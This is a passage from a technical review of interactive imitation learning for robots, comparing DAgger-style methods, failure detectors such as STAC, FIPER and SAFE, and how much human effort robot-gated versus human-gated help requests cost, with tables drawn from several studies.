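The policy then trained on the expert's help. With two experts and camera images, the final policy succeeded in 79% of runs with Diff-DAgger, 68% with ThriftyDAgger and 59% with EnsembleDAgger. Behavioural cloning with the same number of demonstrations reached 71%, so the two ensemble gates did worse than no gate. On a physical robot taught by a person, Diff-DAgger beat cloning by 95% to 80% at loading bread into a toaster and by 80% to 60% at stacking cubes, with 20 trials per result. Li and colleagues later found that on their physical robot, Diff-DAgger's gate often triggered during runs that were going well, particularly in early rounds.

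AutoIntervene also allows for several right actions, without needing a diffusion model, by comparing the planned chunk with recordings of similar moments. It scores the chunk against only the few recordings whose actions are closest to it. In the obstacle example, a plan of −1 exactly matches half the recordings and is scored against only those. A plan of 0 is equally far from all of them, so it scores badly. In tests on nine physical tasks with a two-armed robot, Tang and Zhi report that AutoIntervene led to higher success after retraining and took less operator time than letting operators choose when to intervene.

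### Do successive plans agree?

A policy with two good options can still fail by alternating between them. The robot plans to pass on the left, moves a little, then plans to pass on the right, and hits the obstacle although each plan was sound. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, detect this by comparing successive plans. If each plan covers $h$ steps and the robot executes $k$ of them before planning again, consecutive plans overlap for $h-k$ steps. Their score, STAC, adds up the changes in the overlapping part:

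$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D\bigl(\bar\pi_{ik},\,\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\bigr),\qquad t=jk.$$

Here $\bar\pi_{ik}$ is the distribution of the overlapping actions as planned at step $ik$, $\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}$ is their distribution as planned $k$ steps later, and $D$ is a statistical distance between the two. The software estimates each distribution from a batch of sampled plans, because two single samples might differ by chance. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs.

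If the policy is evenly split between left and right at two consecutive moments, the distance is zero, even though the variance is 1. When the policy commits to one side, the distance jumps, but successful runs contain the same jump, so the threshold allows for it.

Agia and colleagues tested methods on a simulated task with several good solutions, and only STAC had a balanced accuracy above 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. But STAC misses a policy that is consistently wrong, such as one that stalls or keeps moving towards the wrong place. In tests dominated by such failures, it flagged only 44% of them.

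Agia and colleagues therefore combined STAC with a general-purpose vision-language model that judges progress from a video of the run. Their system, Sentinel, flagged 93% of those failures, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate. The model needed video to be useful, since it classified every run in one test as a failure when given only a single image. On a physical robot that had to push a chair, Sentinel flagged all ten failures and wrongly flagged one of ten successes. The vision-language model took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which is fast enough for a stalled robot but too slow for one about to hit something.

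Later tests of STAC were less favourable. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that computing it from 256 sampled plans took 1.45 seconds per step. It usually raised the alarm only after an average successful run would have finished. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the score's total, which can only grow. Because failed runs last longer, a score of this kind identifies failures mainly by their length.

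### Unfamiliar observations and scattered actions

Xu and colleagues built their own detector, FAIL-Detect, from successful runs alone. They compared several scores, and two of them worked best.

- Random network distillation uses two networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to copy its outputs on data from successful runs. The copying error is small on familiar data and tends to grow elsewhere.
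- logpZO uses a flow model that converts observations into random noise. Familiar observations become noise of ordinary size, while unfamiliar ones tend to become unusually large noise. The score is the squared length of the resulting vector.

logpZO uses only observations, so a choice between two good actions does not raise it. Conformal prediction on successful runs sets a threshold for each score, and that threshold varies during a run.

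When the best score was picked for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a physical robot. A user would have to choose one score in advance, so they would probably do slightly worse. logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step and was roughly 40 times faster than STAC.

False alarms became a serious problem when conditions changed. Xu and colleagues gave a green towel to a robot that had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey ones. They also started a folding task with the towel crumpled and a spatula beside it. The robot failed more often, but some detectors that used thresholds from the original conditions also flagged nearly all the successful runs. Recalibrating on successful runs from each new setting helped, but a user would have to collect those runs before the detector became reliable.

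Römer and colleagues' detector, FIPER, requires evidence from both the observations and the actions. It uses random network distillation for the observations. For the actions, it replaces variance with entropy, which measures how evenly the samples spread over the possible values, for example over ten equal bins between −1 and 1.

| Sampled actions | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Half at −1, half at +1 | 1 | 1 bit |
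| Spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 0.33 | 3.3 bits |

Variance is higher for the policy with two clear options than for one that acts at random, while entropy puts them in the right order. To score a whole chunk, FIPER estimates the entropy separately at each of its $H$ steps from a batch of $B$ samples and adds the results:

$$s(t)=\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\hat E\bigl(a^{(1)}_{t+i},\dots,a^{(B)}_{t+i}\bigr).$$

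An alarm sounds only if both scores, each summed over a recent window, exceed their thresholds. Using only recent scores avoids STAC's dependence on the length of a run.

Across three simulated and two physical tasks, FIPER flagged 91% of failures but also 35% of successes. Its balanced accuracy was 78%, against 69% for logpZO, the best of four earlier methods. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window and threshold type by its performance on the same five tasks, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

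Letting either score alone trigger an alarm gives earlier warnings but more false ones. With the strictest suitable threshold, this version raised alarms after 20% of the time limit on average, compared with 30% for FIPER, but it also flagged 57% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest using it where a failure could hurt someone or break expensive equipment.

### Reading a large model's internal features

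FIPER's tests used policies that each performed one task. A VLA may receive an instruction it has never had before, and nobody can calibrate a separate detector for every possible instruction. SAFE instead looks for signs of failure that different tasks have in common. A small network $g$ takes the VLA's last-layer features $e_i$, a vector of numbers computed just before the model produces its action. In one version, the failure score is a running total,

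$$s_t=\sum_{i\le t}\operatorname{sigmoid}\bigl(g(e_i)\bigr),$$

where the sigmoid keeps each term between 0 and 1. The network learns from both successful and failed runs. People only have to label each run's outcome, not the moment when it went wrong.

*SAFE* mainly judges a detector by how often it scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%. On simulated tasks it had not trained on, SAFE reached 78%. The best alternative, which compared features with stored examples of success and failure, reached 74%, and the variance of ten sampled actions reached 71%. SAFE added less than a millisecond per step.

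A running total grows with the length of a run, so length may have helped SAFE as it helped STAC. But a second version of SAFE with no running total scored 77%, so length is probably not the main explanation. SAFE's bigger drawback is that it needs failed runs. For the physical experiments, the researchers collected 30 on each of 13 tasks.

The strongest result from 2026 for a gate on VLAs comes from *TimelyDAgger*, which needs no failures. It monitors the features that pass from the vision-language part of the model to the part that generates actions. Its score is

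$$s_t=\lVert (I-P)(z_t-\mu)\rVert,$$

where $z_t$ is the current feature vector, $\mu$ is the average over successful demonstrations, $I$ is the identity matrix and $P$ projects onto the main directions in which the demonstrations vary. The score therefore measures the part of the current features that those directions cannot reproduce. Left and right turns can both fall within the normal variation, so neither has to trigger an alarm.

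The researchers tested three VLAs on simulated tasks, in 15 combinations of model and task. They trained each VLA under a narrow range of conditions and then changed an object's position, orientation or type. TimelyDAgger ranked failures best in 13 of the 15 combinations. Its policies also had the highest success rate, again in 13 of the 15, after each method retrained on the same number of expert actions. On one block-stacking task its success rate was 81%, compared with 49% for full demonstrations and 34% for Diff-DAgger.

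These tests used a program as the expert and assumed that it could finish the task from any state where it took over. A physical robot also learned to plug in a cable after the researchers moved the socket. TimelyDAgger did better on this task than full demonstrations or human-gated training, but the comparison used selected sequences of 30 trials and included no other robot-gated method.

*SentryVLA* (Beksi, 2026) describes another system for VLAs, which uses the variety among sampled actions to avoid some errors without calling a human. It samples several candidate actions, predicts how far each is from expert-like behaviour, and executes the one predicted to be closest. A separate monitor warns of abnormal states by measuring their distance from normal ones.

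### Detecting a failure and preventing one

A gate can detect failures accurately but call the expert too late to prevent them. In one simulated run where a robot had to plug a charger into a socket, Diff-DAgger's gate called the expert after 9.1 seconds, as the charger began to slip, and the expert completed the task. In a separate run, ThriftyDAgger's gate called at 14.7 seconds, after the robot had dropped the charger. Judged by accuracy alone, these two calls would be equally good. In another run, EnsembleDAgger's gate had still not called when time ran out at 25 seconds.

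Römer and colleagues point out that a detector could score very well by waiting until the last step to decide, so they give less credit to later alarms. A correct alarm halfway through the time limit counts as 0.5, and one at 90% counts as 0.1. By this measure, FIPER scored 0.65 and logpZO 0.60, a smaller gap than in accuracy.

Even an alarm early in the run may come after the damage. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. Reward-DAgger has the same limitation, and Li and colleagues suggest adding a model that predicts the results of an action before the robot takes it. In Reward-DAgger's physical experiments, a person judged whether the expert could still have rescued the task when the gate triggered. This judgment is closer to what a user needs to know than the time of the alarm, but the published score combines it with how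 often the gate triggered.

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, 2026) tested how well general-purpose vision-language models classify situations as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The best configuration depended on whether the priority was classifying situations correctly or warning in time.

Calling the expert as early as possible is also not best for training. *TimelyDAgger* reports an experiment in which a simulated robot had to open a drawer and pick up an object in an unfamiliar position. With the same number of expert actions in the training data, the retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over at the start and 78% when the expert took over at step 80. Early takeovers used up expert actions on opening the drawer, which the robot could already do.

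TimelyDAgger adjusts its threshold $\gamma$ after each intervention:

$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma\,e^{-\beta y},$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the expert's first movements reverse what the robot was doing, $y=1$ and the robot will ask earlier next time. If there is no such reversal and the policy would have acted much as the expert did, $y=-1$ and it will ask later. Otherwise $y=0$. This brings back a version of the single-right-action assumption. If the robot had started to pass an obstacle safely on the left and the expert preferred the right, the reversal would count as evidence that the call came too late.

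Diff-DAgger, AutoIntervene, TimelyDAgger and Reward-DAgger use the expert's help to retrain the robot. The clothes-folding robot in *DeMaVLA* (2026) also learns from the expert's help, but a person decides when to intervene. The original studies of Sentinel, FAIL-Detect, FIPER and SAFE tested detection without retraining the policy, so they do not show whether the flagged states would make good training data.

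Li and colleagues tried SAFE and logpZO as gates over three rounds of training on four simulated tasks, retraining each detector on 50 new runs after every round. Reward-DAgger had been the most accurate detector on all four tasks, but it produced the most successful final policy on only two. A gate's accuracy at detecting failures therefore only imperfectly predicts how much the robot will learn from the help it requests.

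## How much human effort do the gates save?

Gates usually avoid many of the labels that DAgger would request, but they don't always save a person's time. In its main experiment, ThriftyDAgger produced the best novice and interrupted the human 84 times in 10,000 steps, but the human controlled the robot for 42% of those steps. LazyDAgger interrupted about as often and needed a quarter as many human actions, but its novice was weaker. When other groups compared the gates, the ranking changed from task to task.

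### Labels, interruptions and time

Researchers call a gate efficient when it needs few labels, rarely interrupts the expert, or takes up little of the expert's time. A gate can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

EnsembleDAgger can store fewer labels without saving the expert any time, because its rule needs an action from the expert at every step. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) describes what this would mean for someone teaching a car to drive in a racing game. The player would have to keep steering even while the novice is driving well, and the car would respond only some of the time.

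Labels also differ in what they require of the expert. With *ASkDAgger*, a teacher can supply one by approving the robot's plan instead of giving a demonstration. In *TILDE* (2026), a large pretrained robot model corrects the student in place of the human, so nobody has to watch or steer. On a dishcloth-folding task, 60 automatic episodes trained the student as well as 30 episodes of HG-DAgger. The automatic system collected episodes 1.5 to 2 times as fast, depending on the task, so collecting the 60 episodes would take about as long as collecting the 30, or up to a third longer.

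To combine interruptions and time, Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden in the ThriftyDAgger paper as

$$B=C\,(L+I),$$

where $C$ is the number of interventions, $I$ is the average number of human actions in each, and $L$ is the time lost in taking over and handing back, measured in actions. This is LazyDAgger's formula with one difference. LazyDAgger's $C$ counts every change of control, so its $L$ covers only one direction, while ThriftyDAgger's $L$ covers both.

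Biré and colleagues' own method, RND-DAgger, returns control to the robot only after a set number of consecutive familiar states. The human takes more actions per intervention but is interrupted less often, so whether the method lowers the burden depends on $L$.

### The ring task

ThriftyDAgger's main experiment used the simulated ring-and-cylinder task. A person first gave 30 demonstrations containing 2,687 state-action pairs. Each interactive method then trained for 10,000 steps, with the person helping by keyboard. ThriftyDAgger's budget for requests was 1% of steps. After training, each novice attempted the task 100 times without help.

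The paper's main table gives the average effort per successful episode, which leaves out the effort spent on failures. Its appendix gives totals, but these include the initial demonstrations. The table below subtracts those 2,687 demonstrated actions to show the human's effort during interactive training.

| Method | Succeeded alone | Interventions | Human actions | Actions per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
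| Behavioural cloning | 24 of 100 | None | None | None |
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 334 | 1,540 | 5 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 82 | 996 | 12 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 124 | 1,705 | 14 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 84 | 4,153 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 of 100 | 60 | 2,555 | 43 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 of 100 | 87 | 936 | 11 |

By these figures, ThriftyDAgger's total burden was $84L+4{,}153$ and SafeDAgger's was $334L+1{,}540$. ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower only if $L$, the combined time to take over and hand back, is more than about 10 actions. ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger have equal burdens when $L$ is about 61 actions. ThriftyDAgger's burden is higher than LazyDAgger's at every $L$, because LazyDAgger had slightly fewer interventions and far fewer human actions.

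In the paper's later user study, people took roughly two seconds per keyboard action. At that speed, the break-even points are about 20 seconds against SafeDAgger and two minutes against HG-DAgger. Many people would need more than 20 seconds to leave another task, work out what the robot is doing and return to the task. Needing two minutes is less typical, but possible if the person has to walk across a building. The 4,153 actions themselves would take about two hours and 20 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for LazyDAgger's 996.

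The comparison with HG-DAgger leaves out the time its human spends watching the robot. If watching a step counts as much as controlling one, HG-DAgger takes 10,000 steps of human time even if its takeovers are instant, and ThriftyDAgger takes less as long as $L$ is below about 70. So whether ThriftyDAgger saves effort over HG-DAgger depends mostly on whether the person could have been doing something else instead of watching.

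LazyDAgger's advantage also shrinks if the robot has real work to do during training. With human help, its robot completed the task in 37 of 67 training episodes, while ThriftyDAgger's did so in 76 of 86. Per completed task, LazyDAgger needed about 2.2 interventions and 27 human actions, while ThriftyDAgger needed about 1.1 interventions and 55 actions. ThriftyDAgger therefore takes less human effort per completed task when $L$ is above about 25.

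A robot can still need help after training. When the trained ThriftyDAgger novice could ask for help, the robot and human together succeeded in all 20 further attempts. The human intervened 27 times and took a fifth of all the steps. The HG-DAgger team also succeeded every time, with 23 interventions and fewer human actions, though someone had to watch throughout. LazyDAgger's team used the fewest human actions, partly because its gate failed to get help that the robot needed, and it succeeded in only 11 of 20 attempts, hardly better than its novice did alone.

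### Stacking blocks and routing a cable

Hoque and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second simulated task, in which the robot had to stack one cube on another. Both cubes started in random positions. The table again leaves out the human actions in the initial demonstrations, which numbered 1,677 for this task.

| Method | Succeeded alone | Interventions | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5 of 100 | None | None |
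| SafeDAgger | 3 of 100 | 574 | 2,710 |
| LazyDAgger | 40 of 100 | 85 | 1,263 |
| HG-DAgger | 56 of 100 | 201 | 2,858 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 52 of 100 | 153 | 4,196 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 8 of 100 | 37 | 1,922 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 31 of 100 | 109 | 841 |

ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger did about equally well, but ThriftyDAgger needed nearly 50% more human actions. Its burden would be lower than HG-DAgger's only when $L$ exceeds about 28, again leaving out the time spent watching. Training involved 153 interventions with ThriftyDAgger and 85 with LazyDAgger, so the paper's statement that ThriftyDAgger requests fewer interventions than earlier methods on this task is true per successful episode but not over all of training.

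The physical experiment, in which a surgical robot routed a cable around four pegs, compared ThriftyDAgger only with HG-DAgger and cloning. The robot started from 25 demonstrations and trained for 1,500 steps using camera images. ThriftyDAgger's novice succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10 of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cloned policy never succeeded, but unlike in the simulated tasks, it had no extra demonstrations to match the human corrections the other two methods received.

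ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger also required similar human effort. ThriftyDAgger needed 347 human actions in 27 interventions, while HG-DAgger needed 301 in 31. The human acted once a second, so ThriftyDAgger's corrections took less than six minutes. The budget was again 1%, but the human controlled this robot for 23% of the training steps, about half the share in the ring task.

### Better labels or more of them?

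In the ring task, ThriftyDAgger's novice learned from 2.4 times as many corrections as HG-DAgger's. Hoque and colleagues conclude from ThriftyDAgger's higher success rate that its interventions are as informative as those a human expert would choose. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a larger number of less informative corrections could produce the same result. The comparison with the cloned policy is also unequal, because that policy had 15 extra demonstrations (1,317 actions), less than a third of what ThriftyDAgger collected during training.

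The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, however. On block stacking, SafeDAgger collected more than twice as many labels as LazyDAgger but succeeded in only 3 attempts, compared with LazyDAgger's 40. SafeDAgger's interventions lasted about five actions on average, which may be too short to show the robot how to finish a grasp or a placement. The timing and length of interventions also matter, at least for the policies these experiments produced.

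The results for the two versions of ThriftyDAgger with a test removed are hard to interpret. Without the risk test, the robot interrupted the human 87 times in the ring task, nearly the same as with it, but the average intervention fell from 49 actions to 11. The risk test therefore affected human effort mainly by making interventions longer. The success rate was lower without it, which could be because the robot asked for help at worse moments, because control returned too early, or because the novice had fewer than a quarter as many corrections to learn from.

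In block stacking, removing the novelty test reduced success to 8%, compared with 31% without the risk test, even though the human supplied more than twice as many actions. This is good evidence that the novelty test selects useful states. It is weaker evidence about EnsembleDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues did not include in any of these comparisons. ThriftyDAgger without the risk test is the closest match, but EnsembleDAgger also checks the expert's action at every step and trains on every state the robot visits.

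The experiments also appear to have trained only one policy per method. For each interactive method, the human and robot steps add up to exactly 10,000 in both simulated tasks and 1,500 in the cable task, and the paper mentions no repeated training runs. The 100 test attempts measure how good that one policy was, so they don't show how much the result would change with retraining.

Cai and colleagues later trained ThriftyDAgger five times on each of two tasks. The standard deviation of its success rate was 3 percentage points in their driving simulator and 12 in their maze. A 16-point gap between two single training runs on the ring task could easily arise by chance if results there vary as much as in the maze, but it would be convincing if they vary as little as in driving.

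The fairest test would give every method the same amount of human effort. LazyDAgger could have trained for about four times as long before using as many human actions as ThriftyDAgger. Its novice might then have caught up with ThriftyDAgger's, or might have stopped improving because the gate kept missing the same problems.

### How other groups rank the gates

In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) compared the number of labels used by DAgger, EnsembleDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and their own method, CRSAIL, on three simulated tasks. They trained each method 25 times per task, with a program as the expert. CRSAIL requests a label when the fifth-nearest labelled state is too far away. The table gives each method's labels as a share of DAgger's and, in brackets, the number of runs that reached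 at least 95% of the expert's score.

| Task | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | CRSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 10% (22 of 25) | 10% (22 of 25) | 3% (25 of 25) |
| Pushing an object to a target | 54% (25 of 25) | 65% (17 of 25) | 28% (25 of 25) |
| Hopping on one leg | 86% (25 of 25) | 28% (22 of 25) | 37% (24 of 25) |

ThriftyDAgger needed a third as many labels as EnsembleDAgger for hopping, but for pushing it needed more and failed more often. These results also depend on tuning. For tasks that the original papers had not covered, Firouzkouhi and colleagues looked for the setting that used the fewest queries while most runs still succeeded. ThriftyDAgger's budget was then between 10% and 40%, far above the 1% that Hoque and colleagues used. Finding such a setting by trial and error takes human effort that the label counts don't include.

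Much of the labelling happened after the robot was good enough. In the pendulum runs that began with 1,000 demonstrated states, ThriftyDAgger reached the expert's level after an average of 175 labels but collected 1,843 by the end of training. Its quantile thresholds keep triggering requests after the robot has mastered the task. CRSAIL collected 254 labels in the same setting. It sets its distance threshold once, and its requests decline as labels fill in the states the robot visits. Stopping ThriftyDAgger when it reached the expert's level would have saved more labels than switching to any other method.

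CRSAIL's low count isn't a direct measure of human time. The novice finishes each run alone, and the expert then labels a selected batch of states. This avoids interruptions during the run but leaves the robot unprotected, and a person would have to judge the right action for isolated moments without feedback from the controls.

Firouzkouhi and colleagues left out LazyDAgger after early trials in which it often failed to request help and stopped improving. Lemmel and colleagues found that, on simulated balancing and walking tasks, the novice's performance and its share of time in control were sensitive to LazyDAgger's thresholds. Their TubeDAgger was less sensitive and needed fewer changes of control before the novice could manage alone, with similar rewards. LazyDAgger's low burden in the ring task may therefore have depended on its settings, which Hoque and colleagues tuned to balance burden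 and performance.

### Comparisons at equal effort

Cai and colleagues limited each method to 2,000 expert steps, including the time HG-DAgger's expert spent watching. HG-DAgger succeeded in 61% of driving tests, about the same as EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger. In the maze it succeeded in 20%, against 42% for ThriftyDAgger. That 22-point lead is larger than the one ThriftyDAgger had over HG-DAgger in the ring task.

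The ranking in driving would be different if Cai and colleagues had counted only labels. HG-DAgger's expert took over for about 900 of the 2,000 steps, so its novice matched the others with fewer than half as many labels. In the maze, the expert took over for only about 200 steps, and the novice had little to learn from. ThriftyDAgger's expert didn't have to watch, but the robot needed about 9,500 steps of driving to collect its 2,000 labels. That takes little effort in a simulator and much more on a physical robot. The experts were neural networks, so the study didn't measure human time or fatigue.

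Li and colleagues used human experts and physical robots, and gave each gate the same number of expert actions per round of training. ThriftyDAgger's advantage in label count was therefore gone. On average across the four physical tasks, its novices' final success rate was slightly below Diff-DAgger's and about 11 percentage points below Reward-DAgger's. Li and colleagues also measured the return on human effort, which they define as

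$$\text{ROHE}=\frac{P(\text{success with help available})}{1+H/T},$$

where $H/T$ is the fraction of runs in which the expert intervenes. A gate that called the expert in every run, always in time, would score $1/(1+1)=0.5$. So would a robot that never asked for help and succeeded half the time.

After two rounds of training, ThriftyDAgger scored between 0.42 and 0.56 on the four tasks, close to what it would have scored by calling the expert every time. Reward-DAgger scored between 0.59 and 0.77, and beat ThriftyDAgger on every task at every stage of training. Li and colleagues found that ThriftyDAgger often called the expert during runs that were going well.

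This measure gives a five-second intervention the same weight as a five-minute one. These experiments also did not test ThriftyDAgger's rule for handing control back, because the expert kept control until the end of the run. Each score is based on only 20 runs.

*Fleet-DAgger* (2022), an earlier project that Hoque also led, used a version of this measure based on human time. ThriftyDAgger needs a task with a goal, so the researchers could test a fleet version of it only on the robot-hand task, one of the three they simulated. Another of their methods did better there.

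*MoE-DAgger* (2026) comes closest to comparing methods at equal human time. Its gate is based on uncertainty in a router, the part of a policy that chooses between specialised subnetworks, and also accounts for the phase of the task. The researchers gave each method nearly the same amount of active human control on two manipulation tasks, then tested each resulting policy 50 times per task.

| How the researchers used the human's time | First task | Second task |
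|---|---|---|
| MoE-DAgger's gate | 84% | 78% |
| A person chose when to intervene | 72% | 68% |
| Random timing, matched by phase | 62% | 60% |
| The same signal, ignoring phase | 62% | 52% |
| Extra full demonstrations | 58% | 46% |

Chance could easily explain MoE-DAgger's lead over human timing, but not its lead over the gate that ignored phase. That gate did no better than random timing, although it used the same measure of uncertainty as MoE-DAgger. A gate can therefore reduce the human's workload by limiting how often it hands over control, without choosing good moments to do so. The comparison did not include SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger, EnsembleDAgger or ThriftyDAgger, so it does not show which of them would beat random timing.

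## Should the human or the robot decide when to switch control?

The human should usually decide when to switch control if one person can watch one robot, but the robot should ask for help if that person has other work or several robots to look after. People notice trouble well when they are watching, and they give better labels when they have full control, but watching takes up all their time. In a small study, people who waited for ThriftyDAgger's requests completed more tasks with three robots than people who watched the robots constantly. However, people may respond slowly to requests, and many robots may ask for help at once. Several teams that train large robot policies still let a person decide.

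### Labelling without control

DAgger requires an expert to choose actions for a robot that the expert isn't fully controlling. This is easy for a program but hard for people. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested ten students who taught a robot arm to separate one object from a cluster of four.

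Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then added data in two ways to train two policies. For one policy, the student gave 40 more demonstrations. For the other, the robot made 40 attempts by itself, and the student watched each one on video at half speed, using a mouse to mark what the arm should have done. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with DAgger succeeded about 40% of the time.

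To find out why, the researchers asked five of the students to steer the arm through the task and then label their own runs with the mouse, trying to match what they had just done. The correlation between their labels and their steering was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for moving the arm in and out, where 1 would be a perfect match. The students couldn't reliably mark on a video what they would do, even though they could do the task.

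The lower success rate probably had another cause besides poor labels. The half-trained robot often reached states where it had to back up or change direction quickly, and these corrections are harder to learn. On held-out data, the average error in the arm's extension was 3.4 millimetres for DAgger's policies and 2.1 millimetres for the others.

Laskey and colleagues also ran a simulation on 100 random grid mazes, with a program as the expert so that labelling was easy. DAgger's way of collecting data was clearly better with a simple linear policy, but it had no advantage with a deep decision tree that could represent the expert's behaviour. A person's labelling errors may therefore outweigh the benefit of DAgger's data when the policy is flexible, as most robot policies now are.

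Their paper gives another reason to let a person step in. Suppose a racing car reaches a fork between a paved road and a muddy one, and a poor early policy takes the muddy one. The expert labels the turn as a mistake, but almost all the other labels are about driving through mud. A policy can agree with nearly all of them and still take the wrong road every time. A driver who could take over would turn onto the paved road. The researchers prove that in some problems of this kind, DAgger can settle on the worse policy even with unlimited data, while demonstrations lead to the best one.

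Labelling live while control switches back and forth may be just as hard as labelling a video. When DAgger chooses at random who has control at each time step, the driver's steering affects the car at some steps and not at others. Kelly and colleagues argue that this feels like a delay in the steering, and that people change how they drive in response. A similar problem occurs in aircraft, which can swing back and forth when pilots repeatedly overcorrect. Switching between two controllers can also make a vehicle unstable even when either one alone would have kept it stable.

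These are strong arguments against the coin toss, and against EnsembleDAgger when the expert is a person, because the person must label every step while the novice is acting. They are much weaker against LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, which give the person full control during an intervention and collect labels only then. Those labels should be about as good as if the person had chosen when to take over.

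### HG-DAgger's driving study

In HG-DAgger, the driver decides when to take over and when to hand back, and the software records labels only in between.

Kelly and colleagues tested this in simulation and on a real car. The task was again to weave between cars parked about 30 metres apart. The policy received the car's position, heading and speed, along with distances to the lane edges and the next parked car in each lane, and set the steering angle and speed. On the real car, the driver took over by turning a steering wheel and returned control by pressing a button.

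Each method started with a cloned policy trained on 10,000 labels, then collected 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger collected fewer in its last round because the novice had become good at avoiding unsafe situations. For DAgger, the chance that the car would obey the driver at each step was 85% in the first round and was multiplied by 0.85 after each round, so it was about 44% in the last.

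In simulation, HG-DAgger's novice learned faster and more steadily than DAgger's, which became unstable in later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver's labels got worse as the car obeyed the driver less often. This is plausible, but they didn't measure label quality.

On the real car, they tested each policy on the same five arrangements of obstacles.

| Policy | Collisions | Road departures |
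|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Judging from the reported rates, the cloned policy and DAgger's policy each drove only about a kilometre. If HG-DAgger's policy drove as far, its true collision rate could still be as high as three per kilometre, with 95% confidence. Kelly and colleagues say the data are too limited for firm conclusions and mainly show that the method deserves more testing on real vehicles.

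The test also provides little evidence about whether a human gate keeps people safe. The parked cars existed only in software, so hitting one did no damage, and a separate safety driver monitored the car throughout. The study compared the methods at equal numbers of labels, which leaves out the time HG-DAgger's driver spends watching.

Better evidence that people notice trouble comes from the ThriftyDAgger experiments, where an expert using HG-DAgger watched one robot at a time. The robot and expert completed 227 of 228 training runs across the ring, block-stacking and cable tasks, compared with 206 of 227 with ThriftyDAgger. A person paying full attention can therefore judge very well when to switch control, at least on slow tasks with no other robots to watch.

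### What watching costs

Hoque and colleagues also ran a user study with three simulated robots, all doing the ring task. Ten people aged 18 to 37, some with no robotics experience, tried four methods in random order.

With SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, participants played Concentration, a card-matching memory game. When a robot needed help, participants heard a chime, paused the game and steered the robot with a keyboard. Robots waited in a queue if several needed help. With HG-DAgger, participants played no game and watched all three robots in small windows. They could bring any robot to the main screen and take control.

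Each session lasted 350 time steps. The table gives averages per participant.

| Method | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Interventions | Human actions | Seconds spent steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | No game | 10.6 | 198 | 533 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 17.7 | 22.1 | 234 | 448 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 20.9 | 10.0 | 220 | 415 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 33.0 | 7.9 | 179 | 365 |

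With ThriftyDAgger, participants completed 80% more tasks than with HG-DAgger or LazyDAgger, and found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger. The standard deviation in tasks completed was about two for each method, so a gap of four tasks is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only ten participants.

Participants also rated their mental load and frustration in two questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Both ratings were lower for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than for HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. Participants found it hard to track three robots at once with HG-DAgger. With SafeDAgger, they complained about making little progress in the game and about the robots repeatedly asking for help in nearly the same situation.

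The lack of a game makes HG-DAgger's result harder to interpret, but it doesn't explain why participants completed fewer tasks and found the work more demanding, since they could give the robots their full attention. A likely reason is that someone steering one robot can't easily watch the other two. The study doesn't show that HG-DAgger would do worse with one robot per person, or with experts who had used the system for weeks instead of minutes.

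LazyDAgger's result also shows that letting the robot decide is not enough to improve on HG-DAgger, in which people decide. LazyDAgger's robots asked for help about as often as people intervened with HG-DAgger, and completed the same number of tasks. ThriftyDAgger's advantage over LazyDAgger must come from asking at better moments or keeping the person in control for a better length of time.

Even with ThriftyDAgger, participants looking after three robots spent 58% of the session steering. Each robot needed about 60 human actions in 350 steps, so one person could handle at most five such robots, even with no pauses between requests and no game to play.

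### Can people take over when a robot calls?

The user study couldn't show what happens when a person responds slowly. The simulator paused until the person pressed a key, so a participant who took ten seconds to find the right screen lost time but never dropped a ring. A robot folding cloth could also wait, but a car on a busy road often can't.

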